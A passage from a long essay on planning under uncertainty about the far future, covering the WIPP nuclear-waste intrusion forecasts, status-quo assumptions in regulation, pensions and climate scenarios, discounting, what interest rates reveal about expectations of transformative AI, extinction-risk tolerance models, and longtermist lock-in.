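In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of the research on the site for the Department of Energy, set up a panel to work this out. Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991) report in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* that professional societies, government bodies, public interest groups and others nominated 126 people. Seventy sent letters of interest, and three university professors, one of them Hora, chose sixteen. The sixteen made up four teams of four, each with a mix of disciplines and members who lived near each other. The Southwest team had an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a physical scientist who had turned to social science, and a geographer.

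The experts toured the site and had some training in probability. Sandia asked each of them for about two weeks' work over the next two months. They then met again in Albuquerque, where specialists asked them how likely each future was and how likely an intrusion would be in it.

All four teams split the future into factors, but they chose different ones. The Boston team started from ways of breaking into the site and worked back to the kind of society that would do it. Its factors included technology, population density, the value of materials, and what people remembered about the waste. Archaeological digging was most likely if people remembered only part of the story, because a legend about something buried there might bring them looking, whereas people who knew everything would stay away and people who knew nothing would have no reason to dig.

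The Washington A team sorted futures by how people used natural resources. On average, it gave a 26% chance to a continuation of present growth, 23% to a radical increase in consumption, 17% to a breakdown through war or political upheaval, and 35% to a steady state with recycling and no population growth. Most official plans assume the first of these. The Washington B team combined levels of wealth and technology, government control, climate, and resource prices. It estimated an 80% chance that a government would control the site prudently for the first 200 years, and a one-in-three chance after that.

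### From mining robots to the Free State of Chihuahua

The scenarios in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues on the Southwest team, begin with a "mole miner", a robot lowered down a borehole to tunnel sideways through the rock at perhaps a metre a day. It could reach the waste from the side or from below without passing a warning on the surface. The team therefore suggested burying large granite spheres and magnets in the salt, where instruments could detect them from a distance.

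A second scenario involves nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of a cell or smaller, and engineered microbes that prospect through solid rock. The team could think of no marker that would help against these. It included the scenario as an example of a change that no probability estimate can include, so its own estimate omits some of the most discontinuous futures it imagined.

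In the third scenario, environmental or nuclear disasters destroy technical knowledge, so markers have to work for people who have very little of it. In the fourth, knowledge declines and then recovers. Expensive energy and failed harvests bring down industrial civilisation, and after some centuries only a few church scholars can read the old books. In 5623 an oil crew finds a large ruined monument in New Mexico, takes it for rusted junk and drills for oil at the site.

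The fifth scenario centers on political change. By 2583 both the United States and Mexico have broken up, and the Southwest has joined northern Mexico in a Free State of Chihuahua that has almost no industry. Its salvage teams find old photographs of barrels full of tools and clothing, with no mention of radiation, and they mine the waste on purpose. Harry Otway, who wrote the scenario, said that he included much of the detail for drama and that other details would have worked equally well.

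In the last scenario, stasis, nobody disturbs the site for 10,000 years. Congress pays for closing it and then for the markers, no cult takes an interest in it, and nobody discovers a use for the salt. Benford and Otway point out that many things have to go right. If each has a 99.9% chance, the chance that all of them go right is 90% for a hundred things and 37% for a thousand. This calculation treats the events as independent, which makes stasis look less likely than it is, because one durable institution with a budget could secure dozens of them at once.

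A nuclear test nearby gave reason for pessimism about how long the WIPP site would be remembered. In 1961 the government set off an underground nuclear explosion about six miles from the site. Less than thirty years later, the only marker was already weathered and had moved from its original position.

### How the team reached its estimate

To turn the stories into a number, the Southwest team drew a tree with two branching points before the final question of whether anyone intrudes. The first was whether the United States keeps political control of the area for the whole period, to which the team gave a probability of 0.001. The second was whether technology rises steadily, declines steadily, or falls and recovers. Since American control was so unlikely, the other branch determines almost the whole result. Using the members' average figures, the chance of intrusion is

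0.475 × 0.020 + 0.0875 × 0.113 + 0.4375 × 0.138 ≈ 0.08.

Each product is the probability of a pattern of technology times the probability of an intrusion if that pattern occurs. The decline-and-recovery pattern accounts for about three-quarters of the total, because people would forget the waste and then regain the means to reach it. Team members' individual totals ranged from 3% to 22%, and the team settled on a range of 1% to 25%.

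Benford and colleagues also checked the result against drilling records. Companies had drilled about one hole a year in the 400 square miles around the site, so a half-square-mile target had roughly a 0.001 chance of being hit each year. The team put the total chance at 1% if drilling eras like this fill one of the next hundred centuries, but it should be about 10%, since a century is a hundred years at 0.001 a year. The corrected figure is closer to the 14% average that the members had given for intrusion in the decline-and-recovery future. But it rests on the guess that such eras add up to one century. If they add up to five, the chance is about 40%.

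The interviewers asked members of the Southwest and Washington A teams first for an overall guess and then for the separate parts, so intuition can be compared with calculation. The other two teams estimated a separate rate for each kind of intrusion.

| Team | Member | First guess | Calculated from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | A | 5% | 3% |
| Southwest | B | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Southwest | C | 4.1% | 4.1% |
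| Southwest | D | 20% | 22.2% |
| Washington A | A | 30–50% | 37% |
| Washington A | B | almost 50% | 37% |
| Washington A | C | 30% | 40% |
| Washington A | D | 7% | 70% |

The close match in the Southwest team is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Hora and colleagues acknowledge, the members had already drawn their tree and tried numbers in it before anyone asked for their intuitions. Member C's guess matches the calculated value to a tenth of a percentage point, presumably because C had already calculated it.

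The last member of Washington A had a tenfold gap between his guess and his calculation because the guess allowed for guards at the site and the calculation assumed there were none. If present growth continued, he thought there was a 90% chance that somebody would still be actively controlling the site after 200 years. His three colleagues thought the chance would halve every 25 years, which leaves 0.4% by then. This probability affected his estimate more than anything else, and nobody could look up the right value.

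Dividing the problem into parts did not make the teams agree either. They had heard the same briefings and answered the same question, yet the calculated probabilities ranged from 3% to 22% in one team and from 37% to 70% in the other. Within the Boston team, three members' answers about wells for injecting liquid waste implied a 1%, 29% and 82% chance of hitting the store. Hora and colleagues trusted these figures less than the team's others because the members had replied by letter without giving reasons. Hora and colleagues refused to merge the teams' probabilities because the teams had defined the types of intrusion differently, and they considered the descriptions of possible futures perhaps more valuable than the numbers.

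### The rule that holds society still

In 1996 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out how the Department of Energy would have to show that the site was safe. Under section 194.25 of the rule (40 CFR 194.25), the department must assume that for the whole 10,000 years society stays as it is at the time the application is prepared. Only geology, groundwater and climate may change. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification* (1996) explains that the agency had found "no acceptable methodology" for reliably predicting future society, science or languages, but believed scientists could make plausible predictions about rock, water and climate.

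So the department assumes that companies will drill in the surrounding Delaware Basin for the next ten thousand years at the same rate as over the past hundred. It also assumes that future crews will use present methods, and it may not assume that they will notice the waste and stop. For mining, the EPA found that mines had covered about 1% of the basin in a century. It therefore set a 1% chance per century that miners will take all the known minerals within the site's boundary, or 63% over the full period. The agency called today's deposits "stand-ins" for whatever people might want in the future, and did not predict that they would still want potash.

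The rule limits optimism by letting the department count on guards for no more than 100 years and on markers for no more than about 700. Most of the calculation therefore describes a world in which everyone has forgotten the waste but oil crews still drill as they do today, thousands of years from now.

The Department of Energy's *Future States Assumptions* (2009) lists sixteen processes that the department left out of its calculations because of the rule, including archaeology, tunnelling, new kinds of farming, changes in population and technology, and global warming from greenhouse gases. The department has to consider natural changes in climate, such as wetter periods like those of the past, but it leaves out warming from emissions because it treats that as part of society.

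### What the assumption gains and what it costs

Assuming that society stays as it is today makes it much harder to win an argument by choosing a convenient future. The Southwest team thought that if technology kept improving, there was a 95 to 99% chance that somebody would make the waste harmless. An applicant who could assume this would be able to declare almost any site safe. Benford and colleagues also suggest that a drilling crew in the 120th century might dig out the entire store in a day before realising what it was, and an opponent could assume that instead. Excluding both futures means the two sides have to argue about salt, brine and borehole plugs, for which there is evidence. It also lets regulators compare applications.

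Until the site is decommissioned, the department has to apply for a new certificate every five years and update this assumption with new drilling figures. In its applications, the rate of deep drilling roughly doubled between 1996 and 2019, as oil companies moved into the basin. Such a large change in 23 years is a good reason to keep updating the assumption, and also a reason not to rely much on a calculation that holds today's conditions fixed for 10,000 years.

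The main drawback is that the result is easy to misread. It projects how the store would perform against present-day drillers, which is little guide to how safe the store will actually be. The rule also weakens the case for some precautions. Granite spheres that could warn off a mole miner would not improve the department's calculated results, because the calculation leaves out mole miners.

The EPA also did not apply its reasoning consistently. It let the department claim that markers would reduce drilling for several centuries. It expected a panel of experts to judge by how much, even though it agreed that no rigorous method existed for doing so. Whether people obey a marker depends on their language and society, which the agency had just called unpredictable.

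The rule is still defensible as a licensing test, where both sides need a standard that neither can manipulate. It would be a poor guide to design, because a designer can reasonably guard against a mole miner without knowing its probability if the precaution is cheap. Sandia used the panel's scenarios this way, as material for a second group of experts who worked on the markers.

### Population, budgets and pensions

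Demographers and budget forecasters hold less fixed than the EPA does, but they let society change only in the ways it has changed before. The United Nations, for example, simulates thousands of possible paths of fertility and life expectancy for each country, based on how both have changed there and elsewhere since 1950. Its 2024 revision projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2017 revision had projected 11.2 billion for 2100. The central estimate fell by a billion in seven years without any technological break, mainly because birth rates dropped faster than expected.

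The UN publishes ranges around these figures, but the ranges cover only the kinds of variation found in the historical record. They don't account for a treatment that lets people live to 150 or an engineered pandemic that kills half of humanity. A 95% range has a 95% chance of containing the actual figure if the coming decades resemble the past seven.

Pension projections have a similar limit. The trustees of Social Security, the American state pension, look 75 years ahead under three sets of assumptions. In their 2025 report, output per hour of work eventually grows by 1.33%, 1.63% or 1.93% a year, rates that would multiply it by 2.7, 3.4 or 4.2 over 75 years. The differences matter a great deal to the pension fund, but all three cases describe the same kind of economy. Growth of 4% a year would raise output per hour 19-fold. The fund also depends on a tax on wages, so if machines did most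 of the work, its income could fall while the country became much richer. Changing the assumed productivity rate would not capture that possibility.

Budget offices have started to consider AI. The US Congressional Budget Office, which projects federal debt thirty years ahead, published a report in December 2024 on how AI might raise or lower tax revenue and spending. The simplest way to include AI in a long-run projection is to add a little to productivity growth. An extra 0.3 percentage points a year makes the economy about 9% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be. A projection adjusted this way includes AI but stays on a status quo trajectory.

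Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas went further in a short 2025 note, *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. Their chart shows American output per person since 1870 and extends it along several paths. AI raises growth slightly on one path, a technological singularity sends output sharply upwards on another, and human extinction reduces it to zero on a third. The economists saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. The note is illustrative, and no government uses it to set taxes.

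Pension planners can reasonably leave out both extinction and explosive growth, because neither helps them set this year's contribution rate. If humanity is extinct, the fund owes nothing, and if output has grown a thousandfold, the fund can easily pay. This reasoning fails for less extreme futures, such as one where output doubles in a decade and wages collapse. Pensions would matter more than ever in that future, but the standard cases omit it too.

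### How an extreme climate path became "business as usual"

A baseline can also be too pessimistic. For more than a decade, many climate studies assumed the world was on the highest available emissions path.

Climate models need a path of future emissions as an input, and research groups agree on a few so that they can compare results. In 2011 researchers published a set of four, named after the extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. They meant the highest, RCP8.5, as a high-end case, with fast population growth and a roughly fivefold rise in coal use. But it was the only one of the four without any climate policy, so people used it to estimate what would happen without policy. It also suited modellers, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Many papers came to call it "business as usual", and newspapers and planners did the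 same.

The scenarios came without probabilities, so nothing official contradicted the label. Welch (2024), in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, complains that a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance could therefore attract as much interest as one with a 50% chance. Probabilities were withheld to avoid arguments about subjective numbers, but planners who had to pick one path supplied their own weights, usually without saying so.

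Welch offers an alternative that uses a simple identity:

emissions = population × (output ÷ population) × (emissions ÷ output).

Welch extends each of the three terms from its historical record. The central estimate is about 4,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted by 2100, and totals below 3,000 or above 6,300 seem very unlikely. SSP5-8.5, which replaced RCP8.5 as the highest path in the late 2010s, has emissions of about 7,600 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100.

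The scenarios published in 2026 drop that path. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that in the highest of the seven new paths, the world emits about 3,820 billion tonnes over the same years and warms by 3.3°C by 2100. The highest paths in the previous three generations of scenarios all reached 4.6°C to 4.9°C. The researchers who designed the new set judged the old levels implausible because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had grown more slowly. Even if governments repealed those policies, coal would not expand as RCP8.5 assumed, because solar power, wind and batteries now cost too little.

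SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the path the world is on under current policies. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and the rest to an old baseline that was never very likely. The range for the new highest path still extends to 4.4°C in 2100, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

The highest new path also lies below Welch's central estimate. The medium path, which assumes governments keep their 2025 policies, emits 2,814 billion tonnes, less than Welch's method treats as likely. Welch extends the long record of rising incomes and slowly improving efficiency, while the scenario designers give more weight to what has happened to energy since about 2010. If the designers are right, energy has already broken with its long-run trend, and a forecaster who relied on the full historical record would have missed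 the change.

The seven paths do not allow for a similar break in the economy. Four of them use a "middle-of-the-road" storyline in which current social and economic trends broadly continue. Compared with the previous set, that storyline has a billion more people in 2100, and income per person is 10 to 25% lower in most storylines. Much faster growth from AI could raise emissions by increasing demand for energy, or lower them by making clean energy cheaper. The designers accept that the future may fall outside the range these paths cover.

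They have again declined to give probabilities and warn against treating the medium path as the most likely one. But planners who need a single number will probably use it as their new default, because it is called "medium" and holds today's policies constant.

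## How much does a plan change when the assumed future changes?

In climate policy, economists have run the same model with and without advanced AI. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They found that faster growth would raise emissions by more than AI's efficiency gains would cut them.

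DICE treats the world as one economy run by one planner. Labour, capital and technology produce output, and production emits carbon dioxide. Emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys a share of output, which is larger at higher temperatures. The planner divides what remains between consumption, investment and cutting emissions, and chooses the split that maximises total welfare over all generations.

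Ye and colleagues gave this economy a second industry, which produces AI. AI speeds up technological progress and lets machines do more of the work. A dollar of AI capital causes more emissions than a dollar of other capital, because data centres use a lot of energy. But AI also makes the rest of the economy less carbon-intensive and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. In one version of the model, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and in the other, about as much as an industrial revolution.

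| | No AI | AI like past information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Yearly emissions in 2100, billion tonnes, low abatement | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100, low abatement | none | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050, per tonne, low abatement | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2100, per tonne, low abatement | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |
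| Optimal carbon tax in 2100, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |

Under low abatement, emitters pay an average of only $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year. The social cost of carbon is the damage from emitting one more tonne. The optimal tax equals that damage when the planner has already cut emissions as far as is worthwhile.

In Ye and colleagues' estimates, modest AI lowers the social cost of carbon compared with no AI, even though it adds to warming, because it helps people adapt. They estimate that AI could eventually reduce the damage from 3°C of warming from 3.12% of output to 1.81%, and they assume that it will achieve half of this reduction by 2050. If AI did not help with adaptation, the social cost in 2050 would be $171, slightly above the figure for no AI. Whether modest AI raises or lowers the social cost therefore depends on how much they assume it helps with adaptation.

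The assumed future affects the cost of neglecting the climate much more than it affects the best policy. Under low abatement, the social cost of carbon in 2100 is eleven times as high with revolutionary AI as with modest AI, while the optimal tax is less than twice as high. Under that tax, the planner stops all emissions by 2100 in the revolutionary case but still allows 23% of them without AI. The tax also makes mistakes about growth less costly. The climate costs of revolutionary AI are equivalent to a permanent loss of about 23% of consumption with low abatement and about 1% with the optimal tax.

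These figures probably overstate the damage in all three cases, because the low-abatement case warms by about 3.4°C by 2100 even without AI, slightly more than the highest of the emissions scenarios published in 2026. The DICE study also leaves out the futures in which AI would change plans most, since even its fastest-growth case assumes much slower growth than people who expect full automation predict. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put growth after full automation at 20 to 30% a year, roughly as fast as computing power has accumulated in the past. An economy doubles every 17 years at 4.1% growth and in less than four years at 20%.

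### Discounting when growth is uncertain

Ye and colleagues also found that the optimal carbon price depends more on the discount rate and on how warming affects output than on how much AI itself pollutes. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future benefits, and growth is one of the things that determine it. Economists usually write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg.

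Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ is the rate at which the planner marks down welfare only because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

Suppose a project will pay one million dollars in 50 years, with δ at 1% and η at 1. At 2% growth, the discount rate is 3%, and with continuous compounding the payment is worth 1,000,000 × e^(−0.03 × 50), or about $223,000 today. At 20% growth, the discount rate is 21%, and the same payment is worth about $28 today. Its value is so much lower because people in that future would be about 22,000 times richer than people today, so the money would make little difference to them.

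If the two futures are equally likely, the payment is worth the average of the two values, about $112,000. All but $14 of that comes from the slow-growth future. A planner who instead averaged the two discount rates would use 12% and greatly undervalue the payment, at about $2,500. The single rate that gives the right value falls as the payment gets more distant, from nearly 12% for a payment next year to 4.4% for one in 50 years and 3.3% for one in 200 years, because the fast-growth future contributes less and less to the average. Martin Weitzman concluded in 1998 that if the right discount rate is uncertain, planners should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate they think possible.

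Christian Gollier soon pointed out that one could argue the opposite. A dollar invested today would grow over 50 years to about $4.50 at 3%, or to about $36,000 at 21%. The average is about $18,000, so on this view a project that pays less than that per dollar after 50 years is a bad investment. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. The second argument treats a dollar as worth the same in both futures, but the $36,000 would go to people 22,000 times richer than we are. Once the planner counts what the money is worth to the people who receive it, the answer is $112,000 again.

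A fixed payment far in the future matters mainly if there is no break, so its value today depends on how likely a break is. If planners raise their estimate of the probability of fast growth from 50% to 90%, the payment's value falls from $112,000 to about $22,000, and a project that costs $50,000 today stops being worthwhile. But planners can compare two projects that both pay fixed sums in 50 years as if there will be no break, because the probability of one reduces both values by the same proportion.

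### When that reasoning fails

Some benefits grow with the economy. If a project will prevent a loss of 1% of output in 50 years, faster growth makes the loss bigger in dollars but each dollar less valuable. When η is 1, these effects cancel, and the project is worth about 0.6% of today's output at any growth rate. DICE models climate damage as a share of output, which is one reason faster growth does not make the damage negligible. Land, company shares and patents may also keep their value through a boom, though nobody can be sure which will.

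The Ramsey calculation also treats everybody as one average person, which is a serious flaw if the gains from AI are unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which human thinking is no longer essential to production. Labor's share of income then tends towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Wages could fall, but they don't have to, because total income is growing rapidly. For a worker whose income stays flat for 50 years, g is zero, the discount rate is 1%, and the million dollars is worth about $607,000. If most people don't share in the growth, distant payments to them are worth far more than a calculation using average growth would show.

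A catastrophe can lower or raise the value of the payment. It is worth nothing if nobody survives. But if people survive and consume half as much as today, each dollar is worth twice as much to them, and the payment is worth about $1.2 million in today's terms. Even a 10% chance of that future would add $121,000 to the payment's expected value, more than the whole value in the earlier example. Seed banks, food stores and repair manuals are worth most to survivors of a catastrophe, so planners who consider only steady growth and a boom will undervalue them.

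### What interest rates reveal about expectations

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) builds on the idea that people who expect explosive growth or extinction soon should already be saving less. They have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and none if they expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand higher interest, so either expectation should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises g, and a yearly risk of extinction adds to δ.

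When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same kind of evidence, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where faster growth follows. Several earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

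Low long-term interest rates are stronger evidence against near-certain explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. Suppose investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 20% in twenty years. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, a bond that pays out in thirty years should yield about six percentage points more than it would without the jump. If investors gave the jump only a 10% chance, the yield should rise by about 0.3 points, because there would still be a 90% chance that the bond keeps its full value. Normal movements in interest rates would easily hide a change that small. So the rates of 2023 counted heavily against a confident prediction of explosive growth by the 2040s, but they could not rule out a 10% chance of it.

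The 30-year real yield has since risen, reaching about 3% in August 2026, close to its highest in 18 years, according to Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. By November, long-term real yields were higher than at any time in the previous two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession*. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February has been in real rates rather than expected inflation. If AI expectations alone had caused the move from 1.6% to 3%, it would correspond to roughly a 40% chance of the jump in growth.

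The evidence on causes does not support that reading. Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many US estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The paper adds up the changes in four daily estimates over three-day windows around important news. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and most of the rest remains unexplained. The data end in 2025, so they don't directly cover this year's increase.

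Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a change in the same surprising direction. They examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If bond yields reflect the expectations of one typical investor, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The first explanation is hard to believe, because the 30 releases together would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the growth that people normally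 expect.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or to something unrelated around the same dates.

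Good news about AI might also lower interest rates. In economist Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls to almost zero. Investors differ in what they own and earn, so average growth doesn't determine what each of them wants from a safe bond. Blockworks noticed that Maresca had also written a paper with the opposite result, in which rates rise as people race to acquire assets before AI takes over their work. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that falling yields mean investors expect less growth. Progress in AI may instead improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer.

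Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. If AI mostly gives people more of what they already have, they have less reason to save. If it brings new things worth paying for, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them.

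This year's rise may have a simpler explanation, which is demand for loans. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds in a little over seven months, double the total for all of 2025, while governments also borrowed heavily. With so many borrowers, lenders can charge more interest even if they expect no change in civilisation. AI may matter less than even this explanation suggests. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, points out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and blames government deficits instead. One week of trading is weak evidence, but, as with the longer studies, nobody has shown that investors' hopes or fears about transformative AI caused the rise. Planners should not treat either the low rates of 2023 or the high rates of 2026 as a forecast of when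 transformative AI will arrive.

### A recommendation that flips with one parameter

A plan can depend more on how the planner values outcomes than on how likely they are. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to build transformative AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year with no risk of extinction. Building it makes consumption grow much faster, but carries some chance that AI kills everyone immediately. They calculate the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still go ahead.

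In their model, the welfare from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ plays the same role as η in the Ramsey rule. They call it risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare and there is no limit to how good life can get. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), which is 2 if θ is 1.5. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁, where W₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and W₁ is the total if AI turns out well. At a discount rate of 3%, it comes to the following.

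| Yearly growth with AI | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.001% |

At 30% growth, a planner with θ at 1 would accept almost an even chance of extinction, while one with θ at 1.5 would refuse a risk of one in 300. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, from below 0.01% by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. The first planner would build AI even at the 20% they attribute to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the second would refuse even at the 0.38% they attribute to a group of forecasters with strong track records. Most of the public argument is about which of these probabilities is right, but neither planner's decision would change anywhere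 between 0.38% and 20%.

The growth rate has surprisingly little effect on the risk a cautious planner will accept. Raising growth from 5% to 40% increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%, because well-being is already close to its upper limit and more wealth adds almost nothing.

That result depends on the consumption level at which welfare is set to zero. The model uses bare subsistence, and it also assigns zero to death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, bare subsistence would be one dollar a year. If people today consumed only 50 times the subsistence level, the same formulas would put the acceptable risk at about 9% for θ of 1.5 and about 68% for θ of 1. The gap between the two planners would be much smaller, but they would still make opposite decisions for many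 estimates of the risk.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, in line with most studies of how individuals behave. They acknowledge that a person's attitude to changes in income may not measure how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. The calculation also counts only consumption, leaving out any lives that AI might save through better medicine. It strongly supports spending on safety, because even at θ of 1 the planner would give up most of consumption to remove a 10% chance of extinction. It is less useful for deciding whether to build AI, because that answer depends heavily on θ, which nobody knows how to measure for a whole species.

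### Which commitments are most sensitive?

Most people and governments face smaller decisions, which vary in how long they take to pay off. The next table assumes a 3% discount rate and benefits that stay the same each year once they begin.

| Commitment | When the benefits arrive | Half the value has arrived after |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree | Forty years of higher pay after graduation | 18 years |
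| Port | A hundred years of use after five years of building | 26 years |
| Policy to raise the birth rate | Each child works from age 22 to 65 | 37 years |
| Retirement saving at age 35 | Spending from age 65 to 90 | 40 years |

Retirement saving is the plan whose timing most exposes it to a technological break, but savers can change their contributions every year, and their assets may grow with the economy. Fast, widely shared growth would make much of the saving unnecessary, but if wages collapsed, savings could be a worker's only income, as long as property rights survived. These possibilities partly cancel out, so the assumed future affects the form of saving more than the amount. A pension fixed in dollars becomes trivial relative to incomes in a boom, one tied to wages fails if wages collapse, and shares in companies could do well in either case.

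If current trends continue, longer lives may matter more to savers than AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models both. AI raises the return on capital by increasing demand for it, while longer lives lower the return because people save more for old age. Longevity causes most of the variation in the simulated economy. But the relative size of the two effects has not yet been calibrated to data, and the model treats AI mainly as a disturbance to investment returns. Its results are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if AI replaced most workers.

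Infrastructure plans are moderately sensitive to the assumed future. A port gets about half its value in its first 26 years, and builders can often leave room for expansion and pay for it later. Total cargo depends heavily on growth, but a well-placed breakwater is useful across a wide range of growth rates. Power lines are safer still, because a richer or more automated economy would probably need more electricity. A tunnel or dam that has to be built at full size from the start is riskier.

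Education is more sensitive, at least as a way to earn more. Suppose a degree costs $150,000 in fees and lost pay and then adds $15,000 a year to a graduate's earnings. Over a forty-year career, the extra earnings are worth about $349,000 at graduation, but the graduate has to work about 12 years to cover the cost. If AI removes the pay advantage after ten years, the degree loses money. AI could also increase the advantage. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the range of possible wages widens as automation advances, as long as some tasks still need people. A student therefore has to judge whether automation will be complete within their career, and a forecast of economic growth is not enough to tell. Shorter courses spread over a working life put less money at risk, and the other reasons for learning do not depend on wages.

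Population policy is the most sensitive of the four to the assumed future when its purpose is to supply workers. A child born in 2027 will start work in about 2049, after many of the dates proposed for transformative AI, and a government, unlike a saver, cannot revise the decision later. If research still needs people, a shrinking population could end economic growth, and higher birth rates would be among the most valuable investments a country could make. If machines do the research and most other work, that benefit largely disappears. Support for parents who already want more children is easier to justify because it helps those families now, whatever the economy looks like in 2049.

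## Can actions taken now still matter after a technological break?

A technological break could erase the effects of what people do today or fix them in place for a very long time. Suppose the city that is planning a port also passes a law in 2030 on who may command its automated police. If new technology brings a new government with new laws, the old law may last only fifteen years. If the automated police keep enforcing it and nobody can stop them, it could outlast the port by thousands of years.

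*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines longtermism as the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism holds that effects more than a century or so away matter most in today's most important decisions, because the future could contain vastly more people than the present.

### How long an effect lasts

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that some event wipes out the good done by a new institution. The effect then lasts 100 years on average, because the average wait for an event with yearly probability r is 1/r years. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a technological break will soon cut the yearly risk to 0.01%. In that case the effect lasts 10,000 years on average, so the overall expected duration is

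0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595 years.

The second case is an example of lock-in, in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or institutions, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Although unlikely, it adds about 500 years and accounts for 84% of the total. It makes little difference to the typical outcome, since the effect has an even chance of disappearing within 74 years, compared with 69 when lock-in is excluded.

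The expected duration is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. It falls to about 150 years if the chance of lock-in is 0.5% instead of 5%, or rises to about 5,100 years if lock-in cuts the yearly risk to 0.001%.

### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a fuller version of this calculation to test longtermism. The further ahead people look, the more may be at stake, but the less they can predict what their actions will do. Longtermism fails if predictability shrinks faster than the stakes grow. Tarsney assumes that people should maximise expected total welfare, which favours longtermism, but otherwise mostly chooses pessimistic figures.

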